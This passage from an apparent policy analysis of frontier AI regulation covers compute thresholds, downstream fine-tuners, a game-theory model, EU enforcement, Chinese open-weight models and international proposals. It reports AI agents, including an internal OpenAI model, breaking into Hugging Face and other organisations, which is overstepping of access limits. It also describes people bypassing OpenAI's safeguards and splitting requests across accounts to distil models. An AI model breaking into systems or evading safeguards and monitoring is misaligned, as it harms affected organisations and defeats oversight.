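Supporters of these exemptions argue that the most dangerous abilities appear first in a few very expensive models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 32,000 H100 chips 90 days, and renting them at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. Few organisations can spend that much, and those that can are also able to pay for safety staff.

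Compliance has a large fixed cost, so it burdens small firms more. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing a system into line with the EU AI Act can cost up to €400,000. That is 20% of the budget of a €2 million project but about 0.3% of the cost of a $140 million training run. The duties on frontier developers probably cost more, but even €4 million would add only about 3% to the cost of that run.

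A narrow rule is also easier to enforce. FinCEN took more than three years to begin examining any of the 29 title insurers covered by its property orders, and an office responsible for thousands of AI firms would probably do worse.

These are good reasons for some exemption, but neither revenue nor computation measures danger directly. Exempting smaller groups from the global minimum tax loses little revenue because their profits are small, whereas a small developer's model could in principle do as much harm as a large developer's.

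### Why a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated

As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, which can put those models below a fixed threshold. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds a year (a hypothetical rate), a developer could match a model that takes just over 10²⁶ operations to train today without being covered by any of the three state laws next year, or by the EU's presumption of systemic risk within three years.

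DeepSeek reported that V3, its late-2024 model, performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time, and that its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU's threshold.

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe several techniques that reduce the computation needed, including designs that use only part of the model for each input. Distillation can reduce it further. They also warn that some companies may deliberately stop training just below a threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier California bill partly because small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold.

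As the largest models keep getting larger, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The same threshold can be too low to exclude ordinary models and still too high to cover unusually efficient ones.

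The European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is a partial remedy, while officials in the three states can only recommend changes to their legislatures. But the EU's test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and that standard rises every year. So a model might not qualify for designation even if it has a dangerous skill that all the leading models had two years earlier.

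These laws therefore mostly cover the most advanced models at any given time. That suits a government that wants to learn about new dangers early and prepare for them. It does much less to prevent anyone from getting an older dangerous capability, because developers below the threshold gradually become able to build models that have it.

### Firms that modify large models

Many small firms adapt a large model from a bigger company instead of training their own. For example, they may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or connect it to other software. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls these firms downstream developers and the companies that supply the models upstream developers.

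A downstream developer can make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities or by weakening its safeguards, and may do either by accident. A company that trains a model to find flaws in its own software, for instance, also makes it better at finding flaws in other people's.

These improvements can be cheap. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Most of them improved a model's test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. So a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations might perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, but it would still be well below the American legal threshold.

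The EU makes someone who modifies a model responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. If the original's training computation is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields' explanation of the Commission's guidelines.

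Fine-tuning that uses less than 1% of the computation of the original training falls far below the one-third threshold. The threshold also becomes easier to stay under as models grow. Someone who modifies a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would become responsible for it only by using more than 10²⁶, the same amount California uses to define a frontier developer. The Commission set the threshold high so that ordinary firms could adapt models without taking on the duties of the companies that made them.

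Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with the remaining risk. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test a modified model for dangerous new abilities. But there are many such developers around the world, and they may not know enough about the original model to judge the risk. A government could instead require upstream developers to prevent dangerous modifications, but they cannot foresee every change and might become too restrictive. Or it could publish voluntary guidance and clarify when existing law makes a downstream developer liable for harm, without passing new rules.

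One proposal is for governments to start with guidance and to make any rules for upstream developers require protection against dangerous modifications. Governments should also monitor downstream developers and be ready to regulate the few who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

This order makes sense for closed models. OpenAI is a useful intermediary because it can check what customers do with its fine-tuning service and refuse dangerous requests. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control after release, so a rule would have to apply directly to the people who modify the model, who are the hardest to find.

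### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A government might regulate only the firms that adapt models, on the grounds that harm occurs when someone uses AI for a particular purpose. Laws in Texas and Utah already focus on uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak rule of this kind can lower safety.

The game has a regulator, a company that makes a general-purpose model and another that adapts it. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. The maker builds the model and decides how much to invest in its safety. Finally, the adapter decides whether to add more safety or drop out, in which case neither company earns anything.

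In a simple version with invented numbers, safety is a single quantity. The maker contributes *a* units and the adapter adds *b*, so the product's safety is *S = a + b*. Customers pay 4 for each unit of safety, the companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of its own contribution:

**maker's profit = 2S − a²**

**adapter's profit = 2S − b²**

Without a rule, each company contributes 1 unit of safety, because any more would cost it more than it brings in. The product's safety is 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

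Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter, but not the maker, to deliver a product with safety of at least 1.6, which is less than the product already has. The maker can then contribute nothing to safety and still collect its share of the revenue, because the adapter has to reach 1.6 regardless. The adapter makes much less money than before, but still does better than if it dropped out.

| Minimum for the maker | Minimum for the finished product | Maker's contribution | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
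|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In the last row, the rule binds both companies, the product is safer, and both companies earn more. Each company benefits from the other's safety work but pays only for its own, so without a rule both do too little. A rule that covers both lets each rely on the other to do more.

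Laufer and colleagues also worked through an example with one maker and three adapters. A weak minimum safety standard for the adapters alone left two of the three products less safe than they would have been with no rule. They found that this kind of backfiring occurs in a wide range of cases, provided that the maker would have invested in safety without a rule and that the adapter still makes a profit.

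The effect depends on the rule being weak. If the minimum for the finished product alone were 2.4 in this example, safety would rise, but the maker would leave the adapter with almost no profit. The game also assumes that customers pay for safety and that the adapter can add whatever the maker left out. If customers don't care about safety, the maker has little investment to withdraw, so the rule does less damage. The product may not meet even the minimum if the adapter cannot repair the model, as Williams and colleagues fear.

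The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid this effect because they mostly regulate the maker and not the adapter. In the example with three adapters, regulating only the maker made all three products slightly safer, and regulating both the maker and the adapters did better.

### Covering companies instead of models

Some of these problems come from attaching duties to individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that a law instead cover a company based on its size or activity, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The law would regulate how the company manages risk across everything it does, including experiments on models it never sells.

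This has advantages over both American tests. A company could not avoid the rules by training a model just below the threshold or by finding a cheaper way to train it. A test based on research spending would also cover companies like Safe Superintelligence, which a revenue test misses.

The state laws already apply partly at the company level. Their compute threshold applies to individual models, but once a large developer has trained a model above it, the developer's safety plan must explain how it manages its frontier models in general. A company test would still miss a small firm that made a dangerous model cheaply. The EU's power to designate individual models could cover such a model, so the two approaches work better together than either does alone.

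### Staying outside the EU's rules legally

Companies might follow the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose, a practice legal scholars call "avoision". Yew and colleagues sort the ways companies might do this into three groups.

Some companies might argue that the act does not apply to them, either because a person's involvement means their product is not an AI system under the law, or because the product has too little connection with the EU market. Others might claim an exemption, such as the ones for scientific research and open-source software. A third group might accept that the act applies but present themselves or their product as belonging to a category with lighter duties.

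Companies and governments have used similar tactics in other industries. Chrysler designed a car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck and apply looser environmental rules. Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" under an exemption in the international whaling rules.

These are predictions about how companies will react to the AI Act, which is too new for there to be much evidence. But its largest fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, so a company that wants to save money has a strong reason to look for a legal way to do so before it considers breaking the law.

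Legislators can close some of these routes through definitions, as California did by counting affiliates' revenue, but they cannot close all of them. A research exemption, for example, has to cover real researchers, and a regulator may find it hard to tell them from companies that loosely call their work research.

### Models that companies use only in-house

Many duties begin when a company releases a model, but some of the riskiest uses happen before release or without one. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often let staff use versions of a model that comply with any request. Companies may also let a model read and change private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Dario Amodei has said that AI generates about 90% of Anthropic's internal code.

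Customers, researchers and journalists can notice when a public model misbehaves, but for an internal model the government depends on what the company reports. According to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The three state laws cover internal use, but mainly by large developers. These companies must explain in their safety plans how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, and must normally send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. Kwon and Casper identify weaknesses in the California and New York laws. The laws require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but do not define that term. An internal model can change every week, and the laws do not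 specify which changes require a new report. Officials receive summaries without the test data, and no independent party has to check them.

Illinois does better on this last point. From 2028, auditors there must check whether a large developer has followed its safety plan, including the part on internal use, and must have access to the unredacted documents.

The gap is wider for developers below the revenue threshold. They must publish a short report only when they make a model available to someone outside the company. A well-funded company below the threshold can therefore train a very large model and use it only for its own research without publishing anything about it. It must still report critical safety incidents, but New York and Illinois do not fine smaller developers for failing to do so.

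Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers internal models. A company becomes responsible for a general-purpose model when it places the model on the EU market, which seems to exclude models it never sells. The American law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the act generally doesn't apply to models a company uses only internally. Weil and the Commission both say that the act does apply if the model is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

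Those exceptions could cover much in-house use. A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot its developer sells in France is arguably essential to that product. A model that screens job applicants in Dublin affects their rights, even if no one outside the company uses it.

The argument for wider coverage starts from another part of the act, which applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper point out that a general-purpose model built into such a system can also come under the rules. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the act as covering internal use and tests them against possible objections.

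Research is the most difficult of these, because the act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company could argue that a model which designs and runs its experiments qualifies. But "solely" makes the exemption narrow, and a company that also uses the model to repair its products would struggle to rely on it.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. If the court reads the act narrowly, a company could keep its strongest model outside the EU's rules by using it only for research, where the model may have the widest access to the company's systems and the fewest safeguards.

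## AI rules and developers in other countries

A legislature can reverse its own exemptions for open-weight models or small developers, but developers in other countries are harder to cover. A regulator in Brussels cannot search a company's office in Hangzhou or freeze its bank account there. It can, however, set conditions for doing business with Europeans, and the EU AI Act relies on this power.

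### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, ways of offering a model include selling access to it, building it into an app and uploading its weights to a public site. On that reading, Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 in the EU when it published the weights, even if it sold nothing there. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless its model is open-source and poses no systemic risk.

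A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules by excluding the EU in its terms of use. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, the guidelines make that company responsible for the model. This works like a backstop rule, because it gives regulators a company they can reach. But a small software firm will struggle to document how another company trained the model.

The maximum EU fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has revenue of €10 billion, makes €400 million a year in profit from Europe, and would spend €20 million a year to comply. It will comply, because otherwise it risks a fine of up to €300 million and the loss of its European profit. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing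 in Europe has no profit there to lose, and the Commission may have no way to collect the fine.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help developers meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in other ways that they comply. Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information.

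The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is the best-known American company to refuse. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

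No Chinese developer is on the list. The big Chinese developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations, including Meta, had signed by early August. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), signing would make it easier for Chinese developers to sell in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their best model weights, while not signing means case-by-case checks and no influence over the rules.

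Signatures are a poor measure of the Act's effect. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so signing may have changed little of what they do. A company that refuses to sign may still comply.

### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, but it still prefers to use an informal "technical compliance dialogue", according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If that fails, it can demand information, test a model, order changes, impose a fine or have the model taken off the market.

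The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered how developers protect models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so her account doesn't show whether they included any Chinese developers.

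After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about AI agents that broke into other organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases. The Commission has since asked the two companies how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU and what has changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

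Uuk also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030.

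The EU has also amended the law to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date.

The EU can make large American companies answer questions, but it has not yet shown that it can force a developer to change what it does or get answers from a company that has no interest in doing business in Europe.

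### The Brussels effect and its critics

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules become world standards without any treaty. She argues that this happens when a jurisdiction has a large market, officials able to enforce its rules, and strict standards. The rules must also cover something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to sell one product worldwide than to make a separate one for Europe. Apple, for example, switched iPhones everywhere to USB-C charging after the EU required it.

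The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, is more likely for rules about building and testing AI models than for rules about what users see. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company will not train a separate one for Europe, so any test it runs on the model for the European Commission also benefits users in Brazil. But a company can easily add a label or block a feature only for users in Europe.

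Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that the EU's AI rules will spread this way. They model regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate and companies then comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, and companies that still object can leave the market. A country can therefore end up with no rules, compliance, partial evasion or companies withdrawing. When many countries play at once, four outcomes are possible worldwide.

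| Outcome | What happens | Signs of it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries regulate differently and tolerate some evasion | Different laws in the EU, China and three American states |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree common rules or recognise each other's | Proposals for an international monitoring body |
| Brussels effect | Companies adopt the strictest large market's rules everywhere | Most large American developers signed the EU's code |
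| Fragmentation | Companies make separate products or abandon markets | China's controls on foreign AI, products withheld from Europe |

Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to act independently on whatever they consider strategic, such as computing power and training data, and to cooperate selectively, mostly within blocs of allies. They also fear that companies will play governments off against each other until weak rules prevail everywhere.

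The main evidence from Europe that regulation keeps AI products out of a market is that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld products there. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that handle images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones for several months. Neither case is strong evidence about the AI Act, because most of it did not yet apply, Apple blamed an EU competition law, and Meta's dispute was mainly about privacy. But the cases do show that companies will hold back products to avoid a European rule or to put pressure on the people who write it.

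They cited a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as a sign of where the United States was heading. But the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their frontier AI laws.

Bradford's theory fits companies that sell access to closed models and want European customers. It is a poor fit for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because Europeans can use the model whether or not the developer cooperates.

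### Chinese models in American companies

American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation it ran with the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen had obtained documents from the holiday-rental company Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

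Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its main Composer 2 model on a Moonshot AI model, and this became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

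Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are of little use for estimating how common this practice is. Its frequency can't be judged from three companies that the committees picked for investigation either, though the chairmen report that the practice extends from startups to the largest firms.

Little of this is leakage in the strict sense, because American AI laws did not cause it. The chairmen attribute it to the models being cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Huxiu reports that the software company Lindy cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model. Safety rules that add a few per cent to the cost of a training run can't account for a gap that large. But the switch still shrinks the share of AI use that American rules on developers cover.

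Export controls may have caused some true leakage in Europe. In June 2026 the American government's order to Anthropic cut off customers worldwide for almost three weeks. Huxiu cites a *Financial Times* report that the cutoff deeply affected how European companies think about relying on American suppliers, and notes that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-design software. Price also matters to these firms, so the effect of the order alone is unknown.

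The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models may be easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, but said it could switch away from most others almost immediately. However, a company can only replace a model it knows about, and Cursor's customers did not know about Moonshot's model.

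The danger the models pose depends on who uses them. The committees accept that running them on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They worry more that a model could behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that criminals can use it. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

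### The proposed federal ban

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen also want an American programme to build competing open-weight models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. An earlier bill, reported by MeriTalk, covered only what federal agencies themselves buy or use.

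The ban does not need Alibaba's cooperation because it would bind American contractors and utilities, which the government can inspect and punish. If the aim is to protect government systems, the ban can succeed one system at a time, even if some contractors break the rule. The bill of materials matters most here, because without it officials would have to rely on contractors who may not know which model they are using.

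The ban would not affect Airbnb's assistant or stop hackers. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, and no American procurement rule could have stopped them.

*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the investigation politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs. The chairmen concede that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, so a wider ban would be expensive until one does.

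### Training on rivals' outputs

Chinese developers may also have learned from the models that American rules cover. The chairmen leading a House inquiry write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of leading American models and copy their abilities. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) had already accused Chinese companies of this kind of distillation when the inquiry began in April.

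In 2025, OpenAI told the Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and prepare training data, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*. Gizmodo added that OpenAI itself is notorious for using web content without permission.

DeepSeek's researchers answered part of this when they published a paper on their R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. They told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its underlying model was trained on web pages that may contain text from other AI systems. Such text would explain some similarities without any fraud, but leaves the claim about grading unaddressed. Moonshot has denied distilling Anthropic's Fable. Outsiders cannot settle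 the matter without the account records and training data, which the companies keep private.

If the accusations are true, regulating closed developers does not fully control the spread of their models' abilities. Their safety tests and monitoring cover only their own customers, and a model copied from their outputs keeps much of the ability without the monitoring. Stricter identity checks on customers would help, but someone copying a model this way can spread requests over thousands of accounts, as people can split cash deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

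### China's own rules

Chinese developers are outside the home jurisdiction of American and European regulators, but they are regulated in China. Since 2023 companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data, and many must pass a security assessment before they launch. Since September 2025 they have also had to label what their models generate. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). In September the agency published a new version of its AI safety framework, which extends to AI agents and open-source models.

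China's AI rules leave gaps in protection for people in other countries. Much of what Chinese officials check is political content, and checking it does little to protect an American hospital from hackers. The 2023 rules apply to services for the public inside China, so they don't govern what someone in Seoul does with a downloaded model.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

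Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. The chairmen point to commercial signs of the same change, such as licences that require large users to negotiate separate agreements. If this happens, Beijing will have narrowed the gap in American and European rules for its own reasons. Weights already published would remain available to everyone, so American companies could keep the versions they have, but they might not get the next ones.

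### Three proposals for reaching other countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they regulate AI. Countries that join would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal resembles the Financial Action Task Force's lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, except that customs officers rather than banks would apply the pressure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar standards body but leaves open how to persuade countries to take part.

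*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes access to chips as the main incentive for countries to regulate frontier AI. An international agency would check each country's regulation, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Governments would start with a registry that gives each of these chips an identity number, and add random audits later.

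The United States and China could also negotiate directly. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreeing to limit frontier models would be a much bigger step.

| Question | Certifying countries | Chips only for participants | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
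| What kind of aim? | Minimum standards everywhere, close to a weakest-link aim | Knowing about very large training runs and gaining time | Keeping the worst abilities from everyone, or just sharing warnings |
| Do outsiders need something? | Members' markets, except when they give models away | Advanced chips, which Nvidia designs and TSMC makes | Each side has goods the other needs |
| How long would a substitute take? | Little time for a country that trades mostly with non-members | Years, though Huawei is growing | Years for a third country to match either |
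| How cheaply can activity move? | Weights cross borders for free | Smuggling and renting already happen | Developers could move, but large data centres could not |
| Does anyone check? | Evaluators, whose standards may be weak | Registry and audits | Each side would have to inspect the other |
| Will governments keep it? | Doubtful if it disrupts trade with China | Washington already loosens and tightens its controls | Depends on two leaders and their rivalry |

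The standard for certifying countries would be hard to set. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and poorly on testing and verification, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents or for overseeing open-source models. A strict standard would exclude many of these countries and require members to block a great deal of trade, while a lenient one would repeat the mistake of the 2009 tax treaties, which reviewers mostly judged compliant with a standard that required little. Customs officers would also need to know which model is inside a product, and Composer 2 shows how easily that stays hidden.

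Chips are a stronger bottleneck than market access because a developer needs them to train a large model, whether it plans to sell the model or give it away. Belfield notes that the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The agreement would probably work best on countries that want advanced chips but have no chip industry of their own, such as Brazil or the Gulf states. China is the hardest case because it is already subject to export controls and is building a substitute supply. Belfield also accepts that the plan would be much less effective if developers learn to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

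An agreement between the United States and China would cover the developers that matter most. In the earlier example of five developers, a rule on four of them left a 13.5% chance of a harmful release, and adding the fifth cut it to 4.9%. For an American or European rule, China's developers are like the fifth developer in that example. But neither government would trust the other's word that it had no secret training runs, and inspectors in a data centre might learn things its owner wants to hide.

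Sharing information would be an easier start, because it helps even if some companies and countries stay out. Qiao and colleagues, who include contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as Western researchers, recommend joint work on incident reports and methods for checking safety commitments. They leave out military uses, where the two governments trust each other least.

Political support in Washington is uncertain. President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU has backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections will make a global agreement more likely. Even without one, the United States and China may each decide to restrict exports of their most capable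 models' weights. Both have already considered such rules, and either could adopt them without the other's agreement.
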